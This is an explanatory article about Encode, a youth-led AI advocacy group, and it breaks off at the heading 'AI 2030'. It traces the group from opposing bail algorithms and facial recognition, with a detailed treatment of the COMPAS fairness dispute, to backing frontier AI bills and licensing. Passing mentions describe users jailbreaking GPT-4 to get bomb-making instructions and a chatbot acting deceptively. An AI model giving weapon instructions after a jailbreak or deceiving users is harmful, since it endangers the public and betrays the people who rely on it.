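# Encode, a youth-led advocacy group between algorithmic justice and frontier AI safety

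## The two kinds of AI advocacy and where Encode stands

Encode is an American advocacy organization that works on laws governing artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur, then a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, California, founded it as Encode Justice in July 2020. By December 2024 the group was calling itself Encode. In 2020 it campaigned against Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-assessment tools, scoring formulas that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. Starting in 2024, it backed state bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It first supported California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and then SB 53, which he signed in 2025. In December 2024 it asked a federal court to consider its arguments against OpenAI's plan to remove the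 company from its nonprofit parent's control.

Opposition to bail algorithms and support for bills on frontier AI come from two traditions of advocacy, each with its own experts, donors and ideas of what counts as proof.

### Algorithmic justice and frontier safety

Advocates of algorithmic justice oppose discrimination, surveillance and other present harms that automated systems cause, especially to disadvantaged groups. Typical examples are biased bail scores and face-recognition cameras on city streets. Revanur placed her group in this tradition early on. In June 2021, she said in The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* that her peers had risen up over climate and guns but not over "technology and algorithmic justice".

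Because these harms have already happened, the evidence for them comes mostly from cases: audits of working systems, investigative reporting, and testimony from people affected. For example, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, describes the work of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, as a mix of fundamental-rights impact assessments, journalism about data centers and the people who train AI, and research on how language models handled elections in Germany and Switzerland. The election research found that safeguards against misinformation did not effectively protect regional candidates. The Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute do comparable work in the United States. These groups tend to want laws that bind those who use a system as well as those who make it. Such laws limit a particular use or require an assessment before a public body adopts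 a tool, and the groups pursue them through city councils, courts, civil-rights agencies and parliaments. Funding comes largely from foundations with broad social aims, such as Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network. Omidyar Network was Encode Justice's initial funder, according to *Encode Justice*, a critical profile by InfluenceWatch.

Frontier safety is advocacy to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable models, including their misuse for weapons and the loss of human control over them. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the best-known short statement of the concern, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it. The Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation also work in this field. No such catastrophe has occurred, so the evidence comes mostly from tests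 of what current models can do, extrapolation from the pace of progress, and surveys of experts.

Frontier safety groups favor laws that bind the developer. Encode's website lists three examples. California's SB 53 requires frontier companies to be open about their safety measures and protects employees who report risks. New York's RAISE Act adds a duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. The main institutions are a handful of companies and the government bodies with the expertise to check them, such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The donors are fewer and more specialized. According to a 2023 tally cited by Müller and Spielkamp, one foundation, Open Philanthropy, spent $336 million on safety research focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

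Revanur has held both worries in turn, as she explained in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In 2020 she thought the main danger was that AI "wouldn't be good enough" and that people would defer to biased or unreliable systems anyway. Now she fears society is underestimating how capable AI will become.

The two positions are compatible, and many people hold both. Encode Justice's website called the choice between current harms and emerging threats "a false choice." In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI*, Revanur discusses an "illusory divide" between AI ethics and AI safety. From the other side, Müller and Spielkamp write that AlgorithmWatch also takes long-term risks seriously. The dispute over whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm, which peaked in 2023, was about which to prioritize.

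Müller and Spielkamp give a careful version of the complaint against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They argue that under this view, if an outcome affecting a nearly endless line of future generations is assigned a 1% chance, its expected effect outweighs any harm that falls only on people alive today, including grave human rights violations. They add that the 1% is itself shaky, since it comes from polling experts about something unprecedented and not from counting repeated trials. They conclude that the two perspectives are "structurally at odds" because one framework is built to override the other.

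That objection is strong against a method of ranking causes but weaker against frontier safety itself. A legislator who thinks a model might help somebody build a biological weapon within ten years can want a safety plan from its developer without weighing the interests of future generations. Encode's lawyers reasoned this way in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) and the attached brief. They wrote that one need not accept an existential risk to see a public interest in safe AI, and they named algorithmic bias, disinformation, democratic erosion and labor displacement as problems the public already faces. The objection remains strong when applied to money and time, because a grant or a month of lobbying spent on one cause is unavailable for the other, whatever the group's stated mission.

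### Sponsors, friends of the court and preemption

Encode has mostly acted through three legal and political devices, and two of them have names that mislead.

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator whose name is on it. In California, that legislator is called the author, and the sponsor is whoever brought the author the idea or the language, as the lobbyist Chris Micheli explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (2024). The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage". An outside organization can therefore have a recognized role in making a law. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode, as a co-sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53, was in the room for many of the negotiations, access that she thinks advocacy groups usually cannot get in other states.

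The practice is common in Sacramento. In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) examined California bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40% of the bills introduced, and more than 60% of those that became law, had an outside sponsor. Sponsored bills were still more likely to pass when she compared bills that were similar in other measured respects, though sponsors may also be good at picking bills that are likely to pass. Naming a sponsor is optional, and staff members and lobbyists told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that legislators often refuse to identify the groups involved. When a sponsor is listed, the listing shows that the group formally backed the bill, but not how much of the text it wrote.

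An amicus brief is a legal argument that someone outside a case files with the court's permission. The Latin *amicus curiae* means "friend of the court", but according to the American Bar Association's *The Amicus Brief* (2015), the modern amicus is rarely neutral. Courts look for an interest in the litigation, as long as it is not a direct financial one. An amicus may offer arguments and, if the judge allows, evidence. According to the encyclopedia entry *Amicus Curiae*, it may not raise issues that the parties have not raised, make most motions, file pleadings or manage the case.

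Encode's brief of December 27, 2024 supported Elon Musk's request for a preliminary injunction in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which would have halted the company's conversion before any trial. Musk consented to the brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. The decision to admit it belonged solely to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, and the forum post *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* records that she did. Permission to file did not determine the outcome, and in March 2025 she denied the injunction. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had not shown he was likely to win. In the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she called the relief he wanted extraordinary and rarely granted.

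The judge later rejected a brief from former OpenAI employees. A second forum post, *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, quotes her reason, which was that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before her. The post suggests that timing may explain part of why she accepted Encode's brief but not this one, because Encode wrote while the injunction was still undecided. Courts consider the public interest when deciding whether to grant an injunction, and Encode had argued mainly about the public interest. Admitting a brief suggests that a judge was willing to read its argument, but it doesn't mean she endorsed the argument or the group behind it.

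Preemption occurs when federal law blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has this power because the Constitution puts federal law above conflicting state law. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, set a maximum that they may not exceed, or forbid state regulation without creating federal rules. The AI proposals that Encode has fought, including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, would have restricted what states could do. People in both camps have a reason to oppose a broad ban because it would override state rules on biased hiring software as well as those on frontier models.

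### Four tests of a bridge

A bridge organization works on the aims of two camps and is accepted as a partner by organizations in both. Whether Encode is or was one is partly a factual question, which public records can help settle. The four questions below are a provisional test for this case, not an established scale.

1. Partners: do groups from both camps work with it?
2. Funders: do both kinds of donor support it?
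3. Bills: do the laws it works on address both kinds of harm?
4. Price: has it given something up, or suffered something, for either cause?

Revanur conceded to 80,000 Hours that people with very different goals rally far more easily against "a common enemy" than behind a shared proposal. The coalition against preemption is therefore weaker evidence that Encode bridges the two kinds of advocacy than its size suggests. A jointly drafted bill would be stronger evidence. Qureshi (2026), who conducted the interview, describes the coalition as an alliance of family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. That one-line summary doesn't mention civil-rights groups, but it may not list every member.

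Encode lists the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund as funders alongside the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but gives no dates or amounts. This makes the list hard to interpret, because a donor that paid for work on bail algorithms in 2021 did not necessarily endorse a frontier AI bill in 2025.

Bills are the firmest evidence of where Encode stands, since anyone can read them, but a bill about a present harm is not necessarily about algorithmic justice. A law against deepfake pornography or for children's safety addresses a present harm without addressing discrimination or surveillance, the core concerns of algorithmic justice. Counting every such law would set too low a bar for calling Encode an algorithmic justice group. As of August 2026, the dangers listed at the top of Encode's site were bioweapons, harm to children,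 the erosion of individual liberty and AI escaping human control, but not discrimination. Encode's role also varies from bill to bill. It writes that it "formally sponsored" SB 53 but only that it "helped pass" the New York and Illinois laws, which can mean anything from drafting clauses to signing a letter.

Sacrifice is the hardest of the four tests to fake. While Encode was pressing for SB 53 and criticizing OpenAI's restructuring, a sheriff's deputy served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from the company during dinner with his wife. Revanur recalled worrying that the group's texts and its conversations with legislators would become public. But she also called the episode an "exciting validation", and Calvin's posts about it drew six million views, so Encode benefited somewhat too. To pass this test on the algorithmic-justice side, Encode would need to have lost something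 comparable, such as a donor, an ally or a favored bill, because it stood up for people harmed by a biased system.

Praise in the press is weaker evidence than any of these, because writers risk nothing by giving it and usually belong to neither camp. Revanur's age also attracted coverage. When she was 16, reporters were comparing her with the climate activist Greta Thunberg, which reflects her novelty but is little evidence of who would work with her. Profiles also depend on how a group presents itself, and Encode has presented itself differently to different audiences. Its lawyers told the court in December 2024 that it was a network of over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, concerned with deepfakes, children's safety online and algorithmic weapons. Two days later, in a press release about the same brief, Encode (2024) described working with national security experts on policies that "maintain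 American dominance in artificial intelligence".

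## 2020 to 2022: the campaign against bail algorithms and its successors

In California, most people under arrest can get out of jail before trial by posting bail, a sum they lose if they don't return to court. Judges in each county set their own bail amounts. Harris and Lofstrom (2020), in *Reforming Pretrial Justice in California*, a Public Policy Institute of California study, found that bail for first-degree robbery was $25,000 in Fresno County and $200,000 in San Bernardino County. People without enough cash for bail can pay a bail agent a nonrefundable fee to post it, typically around 10% of the bail amount according to Ballotpedia's *California Elimination of Cash Bail Referendum (2020)*. People who can't afford the fee stay in jail. In a sample of 12 counties between 2011 and 2015, 49% of white people booked into jail eventually got out before trial, compared with 34% of African Americans.

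Senate Bill 10, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in August 2018, would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. Before the law could take effect, the bail industry forced a referendum on it, which appeared on the November 2020 ballot as Proposition 25. A yes vote was a vote to keep the law.

### How a record becomes a risk category

Designers build a pretrial risk-assessment tool from the records of earlier defendants. They check which facts went along with missed hearings or new arrests and give each fact a weight. When a jail books somebody, an official enters that person's facts and the tool combines the weights into a score. According to the Public Policy Institute of California, tools used in the state draw on criminal history, demographic information, socioeconomic information or some mix of these. The score reflects how often earlier defendants with a similar profile missed court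 or were arrested again, but it can't show whether the person now in jail would do either if released.

Which scores count as high risk is a policy choice. On a ten-point scale, officials might set the cutoff at 8. If they lower it to 6, more people are labeled high risk although nothing about them has changed. Human Rights Watch, which urged Californians to vote no, objected that whoever controls a tool can move the cutoff to justify locking up as many people as they want.

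The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2018) defined the three categories in words, without percentages. Each court would have picked its tool from a list kept by the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state courts. People arrested for most misdemeanors would have gone home within 12 hours without any score. Nearly everyone else would have been assessed, normally within 24 hours of booking. The table, based on the California Courts' *Summary of Release and Detention Process Under SB 10 (Bail Reform Legislation)* (2018), shows what each category would have meant before arraignment, the first court hearing.

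| Category | Definition in the law | Before arraignment |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Minimal risk of missing court or committing a new crime | Assessment staff had to release the person, without a judge's review |
| Medium risk | Moderate risk | Staff released or held the person under a rule adopted by the local court, and a judge could also review the case |
| High risk | Significant risk | Neither staff nor a judge could release the person |

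This scheme did not cover people whose charge (domestic violence, for example) or record barred staff from releasing them, whatever their score.

At arraignment the judge had to release the defendant unless the prosecutor asked for preventive detention, which means jail until trial with no option to pay for release. To order it, the judge needed clear and convincing evidence that no nonmonetary condition, such as supervision, would protect the public or bring the defendant back to court. A high-risk label also counted against the defendant at this stage, because combined with certain other facts, such as a conviction for a violent felony in the past five years, it created a presumption of detention that the defense had to rebut.

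Jefferson Public Radio's voter guide, *Prop. 25*, said that the algorithm would make a recommendation and the judge would decide. That was accurate for decisions made at arraignment or later. Before arraignment, most people with low scores would have gone free without a judge's decision, and judges could not have released anyone with a high score.

Harris and Lofstrom estimated that at least 311,000 people a year would be assessed. About 142,500 people booked for misdemeanors, who at the time either stayed in jail or got out after about two days, would get out within 12 hours. Around 3,000 people booked for felonies would no longer be released quickly and would wait up to 36 hours. They also found that jails would hold 49% of booked African Americans for assessment, compared with 37% of white and Latino people, largely because of existing differences in arrests, bookings and criminal records.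 Even a perfectly fair formula would not have closed this gap, because it arose before anyone was scored.

### What ProPublica found in Florida

Revanur came to the issue through a different tool, COMPAS, a commercial product of Northpointe, a company later renamed equivant. Around 2019 she read an investigation of COMPAS that ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had published three years earlier, according to *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*, a CNN profile of the group (Metz, 2021).

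Only two California counties used COMPAS in 2019, according to Harris and Lofstrom, while 18 used a tool developed in Virginia and 17 used one from Ohio. COMPAS is also unusually opaque. Brenner, Suk Gersen and colleagues note in *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2020) that outsiders can't inspect the model or work out how it weighs its inputs, whereas some states use simple scoring systems that anyone can check. Other states use COMPAS in sentencing and parole as well as bail. ProPublica's findings therefore gave Californians a reason to test their own tools for the same problem, but they were not evidence of how those tools performed. Metz writes that risk software of this kind was not known to use AI, so the group began by campaigning against statistical scoring, not the kind of system it later tried to regulate.

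ProPublica's *Machine Bias* opened with two arrests. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with juvenile misdemeanors on her record, had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools worth about the same amount and got a 3. Two years later, Borden had faced no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft.

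Two cases prove little, so the reporters also ran a statistical test, which they described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, they obtained scores for everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial cases, matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a person as a reoffender if a new arrest followed within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high together as "higher risk", on the ground that the company's own guide described both as attracting more interest from supervision agencies. The main comparison covered 7,214 people, and these were the results for Black and white defendants:

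| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Labeled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those labeled higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The famous "nearly twice" figure, in the table's first row, covers only people who were not arrested again. Among them, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk label. Press accounts of Encode Justice leave out this restriction. Metz wrote that the software labeled Black defendants as likely future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white ones, and Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech* contains the same error. Across all defendants, the table gives 59% for Black people and 35% for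 white people, a ratio of about 1.7. More importantly, a gap across all defendants could reflect a difference in rearrest rates, while the gap among people who were not arrested again means that the software wrongly labeled Black defendants higher-risk more often.

### The developer's reply and the conflict between two kinds of fairness

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias, relying on the measure in the last row of the table. Defendants labeled higher-risk were rearrested about equally often in both races, so a judge could read the label the same way for any defendant. Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had ignored the two groups' different rearrest rates and had inflated the errors by grouping medium scores with high ones.

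In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters tested the second complaint by counting only high scores, as the company preferred, and the gap grew. Black defendants who did not reoffend were now three times as likely as their white counterparts to receive a high score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) did show that a mistake in assembling the two-year sample had raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. The mistake also changed the figures in the table's last row but had little effect on the error rates in the first two.

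The first complaint raised a harder problem, which the statistician Chouldechova (2017) analyzed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Northpointe's standard, which she called predictive parity, requires that the same share of flagged people reoffend in each group. ProPublica's standard, error rate balance, requires that people who do not reoffend have the same chance of being flagged in each group, and that reoffenders have the same chance of not being flagged. She proved that a tool that makes any mistakes cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

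A made-up example shows why. In two groups of 1,000 people, 500 reoffend in group A and 300 in group B. The tool works equally well for both by Northpointe's standard, because 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It also flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group.

- In group A, the tool catches 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Since they are 60% of everyone it flags, it must flag 500 people, 200 of them wrongly. There are 500 people in the group who do not reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 200/500, or 40%.
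- In group B, the tool catches 180 of the 300 reoffenders. It must flag 300 people, 120 of them wrongly. There are 700 people who do not reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 120/700, or about 17%.

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged, even though nobody has treated the groups differently. Chouldechova's general formula is

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

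Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but p differs, FPR has to differ too. In the Broward County data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Changing the tool to meet one standard would make it fail the other. If the designers lowered group A's false-positive rate to 17% while still catching its 300 reoffenders, the tool could wrongly flag only about 86 people in that group. Its flags would then be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, so the same label would indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group.

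This result makes ProPublica's headline finding weaker evidence of a defect in COMPAS, since any imperfect tool that met Northpointe's standard would have shown some gap in error rates. But it doesn't show that the gap is harmless. Chouldechova also modeled a simple policy in which flagged people get a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false-positive rates multiplied by the extra penalty. When the penalty is jail, the group with the higher false-positive rate serves more undeserved time. She stressed that fairness is a social and ethical idea that statistics alone can't settle.

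The base rate is also open to doubt, because ProPublica and the toolmakers both measure reoffending by arrests. If police watch one neighborhood more closely than another, they will arrest people there more often for the same conduct, and part of the difference in base rates will come from policing. Senate Bill 10 required tools to "minimize bias", but its definition of an approved tool included no measure of bias.

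### Why reformers split over Proposition 25

Reformers largely supported the bill at first. White (2020), in *California Could End Cash Bail. But is This Alternative Any Better?*, described how the bill lost that support. The version introduced in December 2016 would have required the release of most people charged with nonviolent crimes and set up independent agencies to help them get to court. Human Rights Watch, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California and Equal Justice Under Law backed it. In July 2017 Robert Hertzberg and Rob Bonta, who wrote the bill, released a modified version. The final law required a risk-assessment tool in every county and gave judges wide power to detain, and Human Rights Watch and Equal Justice Under Law came to oppose it.

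Expert opinion was shifting as well. Jefferson Public Radio reported that 27 academics had withdrawn their support for such tools, arguing that the tools conflate the chance of arrest for any reason with the chance of violence. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, long the leading advocate of risk-based release, announced that it no longer supported using algorithms to decide who could go free. Upturn, AI Now and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights tried to limit the damage by working within the rulemaking process. According to Koepke's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, they told the Judicial Council that its draft rules needed major changes to protect civil rights.

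Besides biased scores, Human Rights Watch warned that the law's criteria for preventive detention were so subjective that judges could choose jail in nearly every felony case, without having to set a bail amount. Jail before trial also pushes people to plead guilty. In the California counties Human Rights Watch had studied, 70% to 90% of people accused of misdemeanors and low-level felonies pleaded guilty to get out before their first possible trial date. Harris and Lofstrom's estimates partly contradicted this warning, since they implied that many more people would go home quickly. But Harris and Lofstrom had no data on decisions at or after arraignment, where Human Rights Watch expected the harm.

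Reformers on the yes side accepted much of this criticism. Bonta conceded that police had over-arrested certain communities, but he trusted in a companion law, SB 36, which requires agencies to publish a validation study of their tool at least every three years. Sam Lewis of the Anti-Recidivism Coalition told White that he would have preferred no tool at all. He backed the measure because he thought a defeat would vindicate the bail industry and that cash bail would then outlast him. John Raphling of Human Rights Watch, by contrast, predicted that a yes vote would lock in the new system for at least a generation.

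Proposition 25 would have ended the bail industry's business, and White reported that the industry was spending millions to defeat it. Human Rights Watch also asked for a no vote but said openly that it opposed the industry. The yes campaign had wealthy donors too. John Arnold, whose foundation developed a risk-assessment tool already used in a few California counties, gave $5 million, and entities tied to the former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer and his wife gave $6 million. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position. In a review after the vote, EFF said it thought neither outcome would produce a fair system and that the ACLU of Northern California held much the same view.

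### The students' campaign and what the vote left in place

Revanur joined this campaign in the summer of 2020. According to Metz, she worked with 15 other teenage volunteers, most of whom she knew from school. They held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and called and texted voters. BusinessLIVE's *US youth activists fight for 'algorithmic justice'* reported that Mrudula Rapaka, a high school student in Virginia, volunteered to phone Californians after seeing Revanur's Instagram posts about the algorithm. Revanur also partnered with the ACLU of Southern California, according to The Williams Record, the student newspaper of the college she later attended.

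The measure lost. EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) put the no vote at 56%, and BusinessLIVE gave the margin as 13 points. The Williams Record credited Revanur, her peers and their partners with stopping it, but the evidence doesn't support crediting the students. They were about 16 people in a statewide election in which an industry spent millions and national civil-rights groups campaigned on the same side. Nobody appears to have measured how many votes their calls changed. The no vote also included people who feared biased algorithms, people who feared for public safety and people who preferred cash bail. The campaign is good evidence of what the students cared about and how quickly they could organize, which is enough to explain why other groups noticed them.

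The vote did not get rid of the algorithms either. Counties had begun adopting risk-assessment tools on their own before Senate Bill 10, and the referendum decided only whether that law would stand. EFF pointed out that 49 of the state's 58 counties were using the tools alongside bail. The figure comes from a 2019 count by the Public Policy Institute of California, though Harris and Lofstrom later wrote more cautiously that pretrial investigations in 49 counties "may have included" risk assessment. The state was also paying for more pretrial projects through a pilot program whose funding did not depend on the referendum. In January 2020, the Judicial Council of California (2020) reported that the program included new projects in four counties and expanded ones in 12. SB 36 remained in force after the vote, and the council was still reporting data under it in 2024.

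Opponents of the tools therefore won a narrow victory. Nine counties avoided a mandate to start scoring defendants, and in the rest a high score still did not bar a judge from releasing someone before arraignment. Cash bail, which most reformers on both sides wanted to end, remained in place.

Sources disagree about whether Encode Justice existed before the vote. Metz and Mic say that Revanur started it in the summer of 2020 to oppose the measure, which fits the July date given in other accounts. BusinessLIVE places the founding after she joined the campaign, and The Williams Record places it after the victory. Revanur told The Williams Record that when the measure failed, the volunteers already had a team and decided to "become an organization". Most likely, a campaign started under that name in the summer and became a permanent group in the winter. On either account, the wider agenda came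 after the vote. Revanur told CNN that she then saw the issue as bigger than one ballot measure and began to call it a civil-rights challenge.

### Facial recognition, schools and established partners

The group turned next to facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces. As with COMPAS, the case against it began with unequal errors. Metz noted that the technology was less accurate for people of color and that police had wrongfully arrested several Black men because of it. At a summer camp, facial recognition software matched Damilola Awofisayo, a high school student in Virginia, to another camper's picture, and she got an ID card with the wrong face. According to Mic, she also missed the first week of the program. She recognized her experience in Encode Justice's work, joined the group in 2021, and became its director of external affairs.

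But the group's Stand Up to Surveillance campaign soon went beyond accuracy, calling for a federal ban on government use of facial recognition. Alexandra Raphling, a student who edited the group's blog, told Mic that even a perfectly neutral system would violate people's right not to be watched all the time. Revanur said that such algorithms are "dangerous when they're accurate, and they're dangerous when they're not." This objection goes further than the one ProPublica's error rates support, because it can be met only by ending use of the technology, whereas a vendor can correct errors by improving the product.

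Members pursued bans on facial recognition at several levels of government. They spoke at a public hearing in Minneapolis, where the city council later barred the police and other departments from using the technology. In the summer of 2021, the executive board traveled to Washington and met with staff in several senators' offices. The group also worked on surveillance rules in Baltimore and a privacy bill in Washington State. Its contribution to the results is as hard to isolate as its contribution to the defeat of Proposition 25. There was still no national law on facial recognition when Metz wrote in late 2021.

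Some schools had bought facial recognition for campus security or for supervising remote exams, and others used systems meant to identify students likely to become violent. Encode Justice opposed these uses, and its members gave talks to classes, mostly over video, about how algorithms can discriminate. By its own estimate, the talks had reached more than 3,000 students by the fall of 2021, when it had about 250 volunteers.

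In September 2021, Encode joined the ACLU of Massachusetts and the Student Immigrant Movement, another youth group, for a week of action. Students contacted local officials and posted on social media in support of a state ban on facial recognition in schools. Kade Crockford, who ran the ACLU chapter's technology program, told BusinessLIVE that the students' tracking of legislation was "very sophisticated" and said established groups could advise them on what had worked before.

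The Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, came across Encode Justice in the fall of 2020 while looking for youth groups to work with on algorithms in education. By the following fall the two were building a way for people to share stories of being harmed by AI systems, but had not yet launched it. These partnerships are better evidence of the group's standing in algorithmic justice than the vote on Proposition 25, because two established organizations had committed staff time to working with teenagers who had no professional experience and little money, including a $5,000 grant.

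The partners and the students gave different reasons for having young people lead. Sasha Costanza-Chock, the League's research director, told CNN that the people a technology affects most directly should lead the movement against it, and in schools those people are students. Adrian Klaits, a high school junior who helped run the group's advocacy, said it also mattered in meetings with lawmakers that his generation would live with the technology the longest.

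## 2023 to early 2024: adding catastrophic risk to the agenda

In 2022 Encode Justice was still working mainly on bias and surveillance. Its members advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles with no legal force. Alondra Nelson, who led that project, later said the students brought policy issues "to life" by describing experiences such as having facial recognition cameras in their school hallways. Her comment comes from press coverage collected in Encode Justice's *In the News*.

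Over the next two years the group added AI-assisted weapons and the loss of human control over AI to its concerns. It did so in three public documents: a youth letter in May 2023, a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute that October, and an agenda called AI 2030 in May 2024.

### The youth letter and Revanur's change of mind

On May 1, 2023, Revanur led ten youth organizations in writing to congressional leaders and the White House science office. Politico reported that they demanded better technical literacy in government and more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards. According to The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*, the signers also wanted concrete regulatory measures, which the article does not list. They acknowledged what Revanur called a "growing tension" between present-day and longer-term risks.

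Both of the demands that Politico reported serve both causes. A congressional aide who understands how models work can better judge both a complaint about biased hiring software and a warning about biological weapons. Because the demands were useful to both causes, they committed the group to very little. Revanur's comments about the letter matter more than the demands. She told Politico that her group had been "somewhat skeptical about the risks of generative AI", the kind that produces text or images on request, and that with the letter "we're pivoting."

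Politico traced Revanur's own change of mind to a February 2023 New York Times article about a seductive, conniving chatbot. At the time, she worried mostly about deception and manipulation. In July, Vice President Kamala Harris invited her to a roundtable with civil-rights and advocacy leaders. The topics Revanur listed afterward included "risks from advanced AI", ChatGPT in classrooms and young people's mental health.

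Revanur gave her fullest explanation in *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She told Drollette that new catastrophic risks had become apparent over the previous year, and she gave two examples. Users had "jailbroken" GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, bypassing its safeguards to get bomb-making instructions. And an AI system meant for drug discovery had designed tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons in hours.

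In February 2024 she explained to The Ink (2024), in *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"*, how this fit with her earlier work. She said many of AI's problems come from amplifying existing flaws in people and institutions, as when political actors use it to spread lies they would have told anyway, but some threats had not previously been "within the realm of human capabilities". The bail algorithms amplified an existing problem by turning past arrests into future detentions, whereas her later concern was about things that few people could do before.

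Her two examples show that AI can make some steps toward an attack easier, which is a narrower claim than the one she drew from them. They don't show how much more likely an attack becomes. Someone with a list of toxic molecules still has to make the chemicals and find a way to spread them, and bomb-making instructions existed before chatbots. The examples also have little bearing on her other fear, that people could lose control of AI systems altogether.

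Encode probably did not add catastrophic risk to its agenda because of money from safety donors. Revanur told Politico in May 2023 that most of the group's funding came from the Omidyar Network. The Future of Life Institute, which Encode now lists as a funder, does not appear in that account. Encode did gain attention from the change, however. Revanur told Drollette that the group owed its visibility to the explosion of interest in AI and had "jumped into the space at the exact right moment."

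### The October letter and its licensing scheme

The Future of Life Institute was a revealing choice of partner. In March 2023 it had published the best-known call for caution of that year, an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On October 25 it and Encode Justice wrote to eight members of Congress, including Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. In Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), the two groups backed a tiered federal licensing scheme similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed. It would work roughly like this:

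1. Congress decides which systems need a license. The two groups wanted to include general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI, meaning systems that do a single task.
2. The regulator applies different levels of scrutiny, with the strictest for the most capable models.
3. Independent evaluators test for bias, discrimination and behavioral manipulation. They also test for catastrophic risks, such as loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction.
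4. The developer of an advanced system has to demonstrate that it is ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its potential benefits outweigh its risks.
5. If the developer fails to show this, the regulator refuses permission to release the system.
6. Further rules apply after release, and the regulator adapts them as the technology changes.

The proposed scheme would reverse the usual burden of proof. Ordinarily, people harmed by a faulty product have to prove the harm afterward. Under the scheme, serious doubt about an advanced system would be enough to keep it off the market.

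The two groups also recommended a new federal agency, similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to run the scheme. They urged the United States to work toward binding international agreements, in talks that included China and much of the Global South. They also wanted civil society, academics and the public to have a larger part in policymaking, so that industry would not dominate it.

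All four proposals serve both causes. The causes separate only at the testing stage, where evaluators would check whether an AI system discriminates and whether it helps with weapons. The letter contains no measure aimed solely at a present harm, such as a ban on facial recognition or a right to compensation for people wronged by an algorithm.

The scheme also fits the group's original cause poorly. A bail tool would need a license only if Congress counted a simple scoring formula as AI and its use as high-risk. Even then, its developer might escape the burden of proof, which the two groups applied to "an advanced AI system", a term they didn't define. The groups also didn't explain what "fair" would mean, so the regulator would have had to choose between conflicting standards, such as ProPublica's and Northpointe's.

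### AI 2030

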